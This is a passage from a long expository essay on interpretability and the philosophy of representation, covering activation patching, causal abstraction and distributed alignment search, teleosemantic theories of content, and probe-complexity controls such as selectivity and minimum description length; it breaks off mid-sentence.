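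A specific prediction is harder to satisfy by accident. If a state carries information about the landmark, patching in the state from the Louvre prompt should produce "Paris", and patching in the state from a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate should produce "Berlin". General damage could also stop the model from answering "Rome", but it would be unlikely to produce the right replacement each time. If it replaced "Rome" with one of nine other cities at random, five predictions in a row would come true about once in 59,049 attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit preserve it, and the effect carry over to new examples.

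### Causal relevance and causal role

The main objection from interventionists themselves, which *h*₁ illustrated, is that an effect shows that a state is causally relevant but not what causal role it plays. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. They attribute the immediate effect to the disruption of downstream circuits, so it doesn't show that the region itself produces song.

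The objection applies to every procedure above. Geiger and colleagues observe that ablation studies try to establish whether a network uses a concept but don't settle how it does so. Joshi and colleagues note that a steering vector may mix several concepts, so a vector that makes a model more polite is not necessarily the model's variable for politeness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which considers states that may match no human concept, accepts that a state's effect can be well established even when its meaning is unresolved.

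Even when a specific prediction succeeds, there is more than one possible interpretation of what the state represents. The state that changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris" might represent the landmark, the city, or just the word the model is about to produce.

Hu and colleagues reply that researchers should state what operation a component performs and derive predictions that competing accounts would not share. The predictions should cover where and when an effect appears, which downstream quantities change and how, and which stay roughly the same. In the landmark example, researchers could patch the same state but ask when the building was constructed. If the state stands for the landmark, the model should give the Louvre's date. If it stands only for the city, the model should still give the Colosseum's date. If it stands for the next word, patching it in from the original Louvre prompt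 should push the model towards "Paris", which doesn't answer the new question.

Tests like these can show much more than an effect on the output. They answer the objection to the extent that the rival accounts make different predictions. They also require more from the researcher, who needs a hypothesis about the later computation to know what should change.

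## The view that a state must play the variable's part in the computation

Causal abstraction requires the researcher to state the full hypothesis as a small causal model of the task. On the view built around this method, a state in the network represents a variable if it does in the network what the variable does in the causal model. Whichever value the experimenter swaps in, the swap must have the effect on the output that the causal model predicts, not just any effect.

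### Swapping a subtotal

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three whole numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 and 9. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

*S* = *a* + *b*, then *y* = *S* + *c*.

If the network adds *a*, *b* and *c* by first computing *S* = *a* + *b*, some location in the network should hold *S*. The experimenter picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, *S* is 3 on the base input and 9 on the source input. Replacing the 3 with the 9 and keeping *c* at 3 changes the model's answer from 6 to 12. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, but replaces the activation at the proposed location with the activation from the source run. The network passes the test if it also outputs 12.

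An output of 12 doesn't show which subtotal the state holds, though. Each number in this source input is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base input, so a state that held *b* + *c* would also give 12. A post by the Stanford AI Lab uses the base input (1, 3, 5) with the same source, and with that pair each of the three possible subtotals gives a different output.

| What the patched state carries | Output, base (1, 2, 3) | Output, base (1, 3, 5) |
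|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 9 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 15 |

The definition therefore covers all 1,000,000 ordered pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. If the network and the causal model agree on every pair, and also agree when the experimenter swaps the state that holds *c*, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

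Patching is much more selective than probing. Geiger, Lu and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could recover the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location tested, but patching revealed only a few locations where that information played the predicted part.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely pass every trial, so researchers report the share they pass. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

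IIA = (pairs on which the patched network gives the causal model's output) ÷ (pairs tried).

If the base and source were always the same input, IIA would equal ordinary accuracy on the task. When they differ, even a network that never makes a mistake on the task may have a low IIA for a given causal model.

The score also depends on which pairs the experimenter tries. In the toy network, a researcher who mistakes *h*₁ for the *b* unit will predict that patching it produces the source input's *b*, when it produces the source input's *a*. If *a* and *b* agree on 90% of inputs, this wrong hypothesis gets an IIA of 90%. If all four combinations of *a* and *b* are equally common, it gets 50%, which is chance for a two-valued output. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis unless rival hypotheses make different predictions on many of the pairs.

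### Distributed alignment search

To run the test, one needs an alignment map, which says which part of the activation corresponds to which variable. Early studies tried out groups of neurons one after another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail even in a tiny network. Theirs takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are

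*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and it answers "yes" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping the first input's value should turn "no" into "yes". But patching *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "no".

The hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so the variable is spread over both units. If the experimenter reverses the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88 and the network outputs "yes".

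Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a location and a number of dimensions, *k*, for the variable. The method then looks for *k* perpendicular directions, each of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix **R**. With h_B and h_A again standing for the activations on the base and source inputs, the patched activation is

h_B + **R**ᵀ(**R**h_A − **R**h_B).

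When *k* is 1, this is the formula for patching along a single direction. With several variables, each gets its own block of dimensions in the rotated space. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also describes a leftover block for activity that the causal model doesn't include.

For each pair of training inputs, the causal model supplies the counterfactual output, such as 12. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched network assigns to that output. Gradient descent adjusts **R** to reduce this loss, while the network's own weights stay fixed. DAS therefore learns which part of the activation to swap so that the network behaves as if *S* had changed, whereas a probe learns to predict *S* from the activation.

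If *k* is too small, the chosen dimensions may miss part of the variable, while using every dimension amounts to patching the whole state. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the training with different values of *k* and keeps the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns *k* along with the rotation.

Because **R** is fitted to examples, the researcher should calculate IIA on pairs not used in training. A high score on new pairs still leaves some doubt, because the patch may work through a dormant pathway, and patching a learned subspace can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. A low score is also ambiguous because, as *Interpretability at Scale* points out, the search may have failed to find an alignment that exists.

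### The hierarchical equality experiment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first demonstrated DAS on a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) get "yes", and (A, B, C, C) gets "no". The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

They trained a three-layer network to solve the task perfectly and searched each layer for the two intermediate results. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, a learned rotation with eight dimensions for each result reached an IIA of 1.00. A direct search for the best assignment of whole neurons reached 0.60, and converting the learned rotation into the nearest such assignment gave 0.73. These figures come from the pairs used to fit the rotation, although the experiment also set aside 19,200 pairs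 for testing and tracked IIA on unseen examples. By the third layer, the same causal model scored about 0.5, which is chance.

They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The search alone is therefore unlikely to explain the success with 16 neurons, but the same score in a very wide layer would be less convincing.

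A perfect IIA doesn't show whether a state stores a variable's value or only the inputs needed to compute it. In the adding network, patching a state that stored 4 and 5 separately, not yet added, would give 12 just as reliably as patching a state that stored 9. To check for this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran a second search inside the subspace for "the left pair matches", looking for a smaller part that carried the identity of the first object. IIA was about 0.51, so the state seems to carry the relation without the objects.

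The same check gave a different result for a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word implies the second, but a search inside that subspace for the identity of a word scored 0.97 or 0.98. The subspace had seemed to represent the relation, but it was a "data structure" that held the two words. The first search alone would not have distinguished this case from the previous one.

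### What a partial fit means

Most results fall short of 100%, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction to cover them. The researcher chooses a measure of how closely the network's outcome matches the causal model's, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the scores. IIA counts only exact matches in the output and takes the average. Where a rare failure would be dangerous, a researcher could report the worst discrepancy instead.

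Very different networks can have the same average success rate on swaps. Suppose a network follows the causal model exactly on 84% of inputs, and any swap that involves one of the other inputs fails. About 70% of swaps will succeed, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. A network whose failed swaps are scattered at random over all the inputs could get the same score, but there may be no sizeable set of inputs on which the causal model describes it exactly.

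Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an IIA of 70% means that the analysis is mostly right or that the causal model is completely misleading. Geiger, Lu and colleagues had avoided this problem by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded, but this standard is so strict that one failed swap can exclude an input. Pîslar and colleagues instead divide the inputs among several causal models. They call a hypothesis stronger when it leaves fewer inputs to a trivial model, which specifies nothing about what happens between input and output.

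They tried this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, after training it to evaluate short logical expressions. When they required every swap to succeed, single causal models covered half of the inputs or fewer, while two combinations of models covered 75% and 88%. But the task has only 64 possible inputs, and the method uses the swap results to decide which model applies to each input. The combined models describe what the network did on those inputs, and there were no others to test them on.

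### Networks that fit several causal models

More than one causal model often fits the same network, and this need not be a problem. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. One causal model has a variable for every comparison. Another has variables only for the list after each pass, and a third only for the sorted result. All three are true of the same process, because the second and third only leave out details of the first.

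Similarly, for the hierarchical equality network, a causal model with a variable for the left pair alone scored up to 0.99, which fits the success of the model with variables for both pairs.

Other cases are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then used DAS at each layer to look for seven quantities: each number, the sum of each pair, and the total. Through layer 4 they could find each number separately, and at layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, every candidate except the total fitted partially. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best among the pairs, which makes sense because when GPT-2 processes the second number, it has access to the first but not the third.

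The total fitted perfectly at every layer, including layers where the network had not yet added anything. The total is the trivial model for this task. Patching everything that affects the answer always produces the source input's answer, whether the state holds a finished total or three separate numbers. So a perfect IIA for "the total" at layer 1 does not show that layer 1 represents the total.

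One way to choose a causal model is to compare several that all solve the task. *Interpretability at Scale* did this with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the task of determining whether a price fell between two limits. A causal model with two true-or-false variables fitted Alpaca, and the alignment held up when the inputs and instructions changed. Such a comparison can only rank causal models that have already been proposed. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an algorithm can find a causal abstraction without a proposed model, but only for systems whose connections have a particular simple structure.

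### Content inherited from a causal role

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains why playing a variable's part would give a state meaning. Its example is a version of hierarchical equality in which one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. The paper assumes that the inputs and outputs already stand for something. A variable in the causal model then gets its content from its causal role between them. For example, a variable that is 1 when the two faces have the same expression, and that the model then compares with the result for the shapes, stands for "those two faces have the same expression". The corresponding state in the network has the same causes and effects, so it inherits that content.

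On this account, a state carries information about the faces and the system uses that information, so the state meets two of Harding's three criteria. The third, that the state can misrepresent, is harder to meet. If the network treats two different faces as the same, a more complicated causal model that includes this behavior will fit the network better than the simple one, and under that model the behavior is not a mistake. Calling it a mistake requires a reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate model.

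The account also depends on which alignment maps one allows. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with two internal units. One compares the first pair of inputs. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. The first unit has no effect on the output, and no unit compares the second pair. But the two units together determine whether the second pair matches, so a suitable change of variables turns the circuit into the two-comparison algorithm. Under that change, "setting" the first comparison means rewriting how the other unit computes its value. With no limit on the map, almost any network implements any algorithm that solves its task.

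Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation shows how to control the circuit. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much, and they propose to judge such claims by how well they predict what the system will do in new cases. If we say that a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to cope when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state represented, at best, sameness within a limited range of objects.

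Researchers can test a network by fitting an alignment on one kind of input and trying it, unchanged, on another. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which researchers located causal variables with linear maps, which helped them predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

Under this proposal, a representational claim can fail even when IIA is good on familiar inputs. The proposal also weakens the idea that a state's causal role determines what it represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard see little need for more than a causal abstraction when the network and the set of inputs are fixed. But researchers almost always want to know about behaviour they haven't observed, including behaviour after further training, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that this also requires knowing how the system learns.

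## The view that representation requires a function and the possibility of error

Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could misrepresent it, which a mere correlate can't do. Smoke carries information about fire, but if a smoke machine fills a room where nothing is burning, any mistake is the observer's. The philosopher Fred Dretske treated information as something that can't be false, so a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that equating representation with information in this sense would rule out misrepresentation.

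If a state represents whatever causes it, it also can't be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of crumpled paper blowing down a street and causing someone's "cat" state. The state must then mean "cat or crumpled paper". Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Adding the state's effects to the rule doesn't solve it. If the person calls out to the paper as if to a cat, the state has its usual effect, and an intervention would reveal the same causal link whether or not a cat was there.

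The usual remedy appeals to functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts helped our ancestors survive by pumping. A thing can fail to perform its function, as a damaged heart does. So if a state has the function of indicating cats, it can fail by occurring in response to paper. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic and often compare them using the example of a frog.

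### What the frog's visual state represents

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move across its view, which in the wild are often flies. If the frog snaps at a pellet someone flicks past it, its visual state is in error if that state represents food, but not if it represents just a small, dark, moving thing.

For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates food, in given surroundings, only if the probability of food when the state occurs is 1. According to Stich's summary, conditioning links the state to a movement because of what the state indicates, and indicating that thing then becomes the state's function. In the frog, natural selection would have made this link. If the visual state came to trigger snapping because it indicated flies, then its occurrence in response to a pellet is an error.

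Dretske illustrated a problem with this view using ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, and someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The frog's state likewise indicated flies only by indicating dark, moving things. Dretske answered that a creature's states have a definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then the state has no fixed list of nearer signals to indicate instead. But this seems to exclude innate detectors like the frog's, and he later dropped it as a general requirement.

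Ruth Millikan starts from the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped, so the state represents frog food and is in error when a pellet triggers it. The match between state and food need only have held often enough to be useful, which avoids Dretske's demand for perfect reliability. Critics reply that this method makes content too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow would also have prevented the benefit, so perhaps the state represents "uninfected food with no crow about".

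Karen Neander objects that the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected the system for responding to it. On her account, the state represents something small, dark and moving, so responding to the pellet is not an error. The state can still misrepresent, as when frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

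According to Shea (2018), a system has a task function when it reliably achieves some outcome across varied conditions, and when evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised that behaviour. A state's content is the correlation (or, in a map, the matching structure) that best explains how the behaviour succeeded and became stable. For the frog, the outcome is getting fed, and the correlation between the visual state and food explains why snapping achieved it. The frog therefore again misrepresents the pellet as food. But a full explanation would also include the correlation with dark, moving things, so some of the ambiguity remains.

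*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many earlier solutions to this problem is convincing. Bergman (2024) argues that teleosemantics can accept some indeterminacy. This indeterminacy may be tolerable in the case of frogs, but it leaves open whether a particular response was a mistake.

### Harding's criteria as experiments

Harding turns these ideas into tests for language models without choosing among the theories. Her three criteria are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the network uses this information to perform a task, and that an activation could misrepresent the property. A task consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition.

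The test for information is whether a probe can predict the property from the network's activations on new inputs. The test applies to the whole pattern of activations across the task, because a single activation by itself can't correlate with anything.

The test for use adds an intervention that must make the probe less certain about the property while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse in a way that fits the loss of that information, the network was using the information. Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation, Harding requires the intervention to work on every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

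To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter picks an input on which the network fails and changes the activation so that the probes' outputs move towards the correct answer, again without altering other properties. If the network's output improves in the expected way, the original activation misrepresented the property. In the "waltzes" example, changing the activation so that the probes output "noun" instead of "verb" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

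These experiments are ideals, since no one can train every suitable probe or check every other property. Harding suggests sampling several probes, controlling for the properties that figure in rival explanations, and comparing the result with the effects of random changes of the same size, which gives evidence that comes in degrees.

### A plural state for a singular subject

Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "are". A researcher suspects that an activation represents the subject as plural. Across many sentences, a probe reads the subject's number from this location accurately, so the pattern carries the information. The researcher then tests for use on a sentence that the model gets right, and for misrepresentation on the one it gets wrong. With made-up figures, the results might look like this:

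| Sentence and intervention | Probe: subject is singular | Model: "is" | Model: "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man with the dogs", unchanged | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Same sentence, number information removed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "The man with the children", unchanged | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Same sentence, probe moved towards "singular" | 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the second row, the probe's uncertainty rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, and the model no longer favours either verb form. In the last row, the probe's penalty for the true answer falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15, and the model switches to the right verb. Together, these results would support the claim that the activation misrepresented the subject as plural.

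The kind of change matters as well as its size. If removing the number information had made the model predict "was" instead of "is", performance might have fallen, but the verb would still be singular. Harding would take this unexpected change as a sign that the intervention had disturbed some other property, such as tense. If changing the probe's reading from "plural" to "singular" had left the model predicting "are", the "plural" reading would not explain the model's mistake.

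The test can also distinguish errors made by a network from errors made by a probe. In the toy network, defining representation by readout implied that *h*₁ misrepresented *b* whenever the probe was wrong. Correcting the probe's answers on those inputs would require reversing *h*₁, which also reverses the output. If the task is to output *a*, this makes the output worse, so by Harding's test *h*₁ was not misrepresenting *b*.

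But the test doesn't solve the frog's problem. Suppose the earlier layers set this activation by looking only at the nearest noun, "children", which usually has the same number as the subject. Neander's reasoning implies that the activation correctly represents a plural nearby noun, and that the later layers make the mistake by using it to choose the verb. Millikan's reasoning implies that the activation misrepresents the subject, because the later layers need the subject's number to choose the right verb. Changing the activation to "singular" fixes the verb whichever account is right. A researcher could vary the two nouns separately to find out which one controls the activation, but this wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides already agree that the nearest noun does.

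### Yetman's objections

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of Harding's approach but objects to two parts of it. In his view, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He doesn't claim that these conditions are necessary.

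He first objects that tying representation to one task makes it explain too little. Having a map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, if an activation represents the subject's number, it should help explain more than the next verb. It might also affect whether the model later writes "himself" or "themselves". Yetman doesn't consider this a serious fault given Harding's practical aims. Researchers could partly meet the objection by repeating her tests on several tasks that depend on the same property.

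His second objection is that misrepresentation need not be a condition of representation. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly is as useful as a perfect map to a driver who stays on the highways. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Because accuracy and success do not always go together, Yetman argues, representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the criterion, calling it redundant for its purposes.

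The maps count against inferring errors in a representation from failures in performance, but they don't show that something can represent without being able to misrepresent. The first map is mostly wrong, and it is still a map. Harding already allows that a misrepresentation won't always make performance worse, but her experimental test detects only those that do. In "The man with the children slept", the verb would have the same form if the subject were plural, so correcting an activation that misrepresented the subject's number might not change the output.

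Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary on Shea's book of the same name, raises a related worry about tying content to success. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. This is neither a success nor a failure, but psychologists would surely explain it with representations. Shea accepts in reply that much of cognitive science probably doesn't set out to explain success and failure explicitly, but maintains that explaining behaviour is one of its central concerns.

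Baker and colleagues describe two ways to keep the possibility of error without appealing to a history of success. If we assume that faces matter more to an animal than objects that look like faces, we can count a face response to such an object as an error. Or, if we count only linearly decodable information, we can treat the mistakes of the best linear decoder as misrepresentations. The second standard is very easy to meet. Even the best linear probe for whether *a* and *b* agree makes mistakes, so the toy network would misrepresent something it never uses.

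### Whether training can supply a function

On Shea's theory, functions can come from learning. Rupert illustrates this with people who learn to sort images into two kinds. Units in their neural systems come to correlate with the images, and because of this correlation the people often sort correctly. The rewards for correct sorting entrench the procedure, and the units thereby come to represent the images.

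Gradient descent strengthens a state's influence on a network's output when doing so would reduce the error, and whether it would depends on what the state correlates with. So a trained state often has its effects because of what it carried information about, much as in Dretske's account, though the correlation need not be perfect.

The toy network shows how this can happen. Keep *h*₁ = *a* and *h*₂ = *b*, start both output weights at zero, and train the network to output *a*, using squared error, on inputs where *a* and *b* agree 90% of the time. The average of *a* × *b* is then 0.8, and gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

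(1 − *w*₁) − 0.8*w*₂ for *w*₁, and 0.8(1 − *w*₁) − *w*₂ for *w*₂.

Both weights grow at first, because *b* helps to predict *a*. With small steps, *w*₂ rises to about 0.34 and then returns to zero as *w*₁ approaches 1. The network therefore used *h*₂ for part of its training, and training favoured this because *h*₂ correlated with *a*. Shea's account would suggest that *h*₂ represented *a* during that period, and misrepresented it whenever *a* and *b* differed. Afterwards *h*₂ resembles an emu's wings, which descend from wings that evolution selected for flight but are no longer for flying. Because of such cases, some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function. On that view, *h*₂ has no function in the finished network.

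Large language models have more complicated histories. Developers first train them to predict text and then adjust them with different objectives. Models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. Harding leaves open whether such learning counts as the kind of stabilising process that Shea's theory requires.

If history matters, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would talk and act like Davidson, but he would have no history of evolution or learning, so on a teleosemantic theory his thoughts would be about nothing. The equivalent for a network would be a random number generator that happened to produce the weights of a trained language model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results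 on both networks, but only the trained one would represent anything. (An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its weights are what they are as a result of training.)

Many people find this verdict hard to accept. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that intuitions about imaginary cases can't settle what representation is, just as a liquid that passes for water in everyday use isn't water if its chemical composition is different. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, prefer Shea's more moderate answer that Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. On this view, an accidental network could acquire settled content only if further training or some other process stabilised its behaviour.

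Real language models, unlike Swampman, have a training history, so his case doesn't rule out that they represent things. Landau and Keren complain that researchers often don't say what fixes the content of a model's states. They criticise the claim, based on similarities between models' activations, that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Such similarities don't show what any state represents, or which of its occurrences are errors. They argue that to establish this, researchers need to find out what the states do in the model and which later processes use them.

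Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a system comes to represent anything in the first place. Teleosemantics explains the content of states that a system already uses to guide its behaviour but, according to Wu, it doesn't explain how that kind of use began. Wu accepts that training can produce "statistical encodings", which capture regularities in data, without any earlier representations. For Wu, these encodings stand for things only if later operations are sensitive to what the encodings are about and if the system's own organisation, not just an outside observer, makes some of their occurrences incorrect.

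Training partly answers Wu's objection. It starts from random weights and shapes a state together with the layers that read it, so nothing has to be using the state as a representation beforehand. But the procedure that compares outputs with correct answers is usually absent when people later use the model, so whether errors count as errors for the system itself depends on whether the system includes the training process. Wu doesn't dispute teleosemantics as an account of what existing representations are about, so the objection matters less to a researcher who already has reason to think that a model represents something.

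### Functions supplied by the analyst

Patching and causal abstraction don't show which outputs are mistakes, because a more complicated causal model can include any apparent error as part of the algorithm. A function provides a standard for identifying mistakes and, on the historical theories, also helps explain why the state has its effects.

The main reply is that the analyst supplies the function. Harding openly stipulates the task. Frances Egan has criticised Shea's theory on similar grounds. According to Shea's summary, she argues that the theory has an unrecognised pragmatic element and gives content no explanatory role. Wu describes Egan's *How to think about mental content* as treating content as part of a theorist's interpretation of a system, not as something the system's physical states have independently of the theorist.

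Networks may seem less open to this reply than frogs are, because developers write down the objective and can keep the training data. But people chose that objective. Rupert notes that Shea largely sets aside functions that people assign to a system, because people's intentions already have content, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. A defender can answer that training strengthened some states because of their correlations, whatever the developers intended.

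Even a known objective may not settle what counts as an error. A model trained to predict text should continue "The man with the children" with "are" if most writers in its training data do. The activation that led to "are" then helped the model succeed at predicting text, but it led to a mistake if the task is to write grammatical English. The analyst's choice of task matters much less for "The man are", which is both ungrammatical and rare.

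## How complex a probe or mapping may be before it proves nothing

If a network computes a different activation for every input, a large enough lookup table can predict anything about the input by listing each activation beside the right answer. We would learn nothing about the network from the table's success. Probes and alignment maps can come close to such a table because researchers fit both to examples. Researchers first debated how to prevent this in probes, and later in causal abstraction.

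### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Its control task randomly gives each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps that tag for every occurrence, so "waltzes" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. The tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

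These are their results for the first context-sensitive layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improved the probe's accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but made it far better at memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, compared with 93.0% on the control. A simpler probe scored only 89.0% on the real task, so Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about syntax may need a non-linear probe.

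Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, so a probe there can rely more on memorizing each word's usual tag.

According to Barez and colleagues, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property, while low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited spurious features. The first claim seems too strong, because a probe that detected only how common a word is would do badly on random tags and so could look selective without reading part of speech.

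*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy, a probe's accuracy on random tags, reflects only the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, the probe would rank worst of those compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. To learn random tags, a probe must identify which word is present, and it gets that information from the activation. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the activation and the probe, as Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers implies.

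Researchers still use the method, designing controls to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

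### The case for using the best probe available

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against any limit on the probe. In their view, probing is meant to estimate the mutual information between the activation and the property. A probe's average penalty can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activation is known. Apart from sampling error, every probe therefore underestimates the mutual information, and the most accurate probe comes closest. On this view, it makes no difference whether the activation encodes the property or the probe has "learned the task".

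They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words. The best way to solve a control task is to memorise the tag for each word in the training data and assign the most common tag to any other word.

But Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect probe would reveal facts only about language, not about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so its activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but leave the definition of "easily" to future work.

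Their own experiments show why this is hard to avoid. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which assigns each word a list of numbers regardless of context, in eleven languages. BERT's activations identify the word, so they can't contain less information than fastText's numbers. Yet in six languages, the best of the 50 probes trained for each estimate found less information about part of speech in BERT than in fastText. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probes had too little data to extract all the information, so even the best probe's result partly reflected how easy the information was to extract.

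### Charging for the probe's complexity

Usable information defines ease of extraction by fixing a family of probes in advance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead allow a complex probe but include its complexity in the measurement. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Bob can use it to predict most of the labels, but Alice has to send him the probe too. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the probe and correct its predictions.

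One way to calculate this is the online code, in which Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small block of labels without compression, and she and the receiver both train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 two-valued labels and Alice sends the first 100 at 1 bit each. If the resulting probe gives the correct value of each remaining label a probability of 0.9, each of those labels takes 0.15 bits and the message takes about 237 bits. If the probe has learned nothing that carries over to new examples, the message takes 1,000 bits. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well will therefore have a long code, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

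The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly, and less for weights that need not be precise. Voita and Titov applied both to ELMo with the two-hidden-layer probe that had scored so poorly on selectivity. The variational code gave these lengths:
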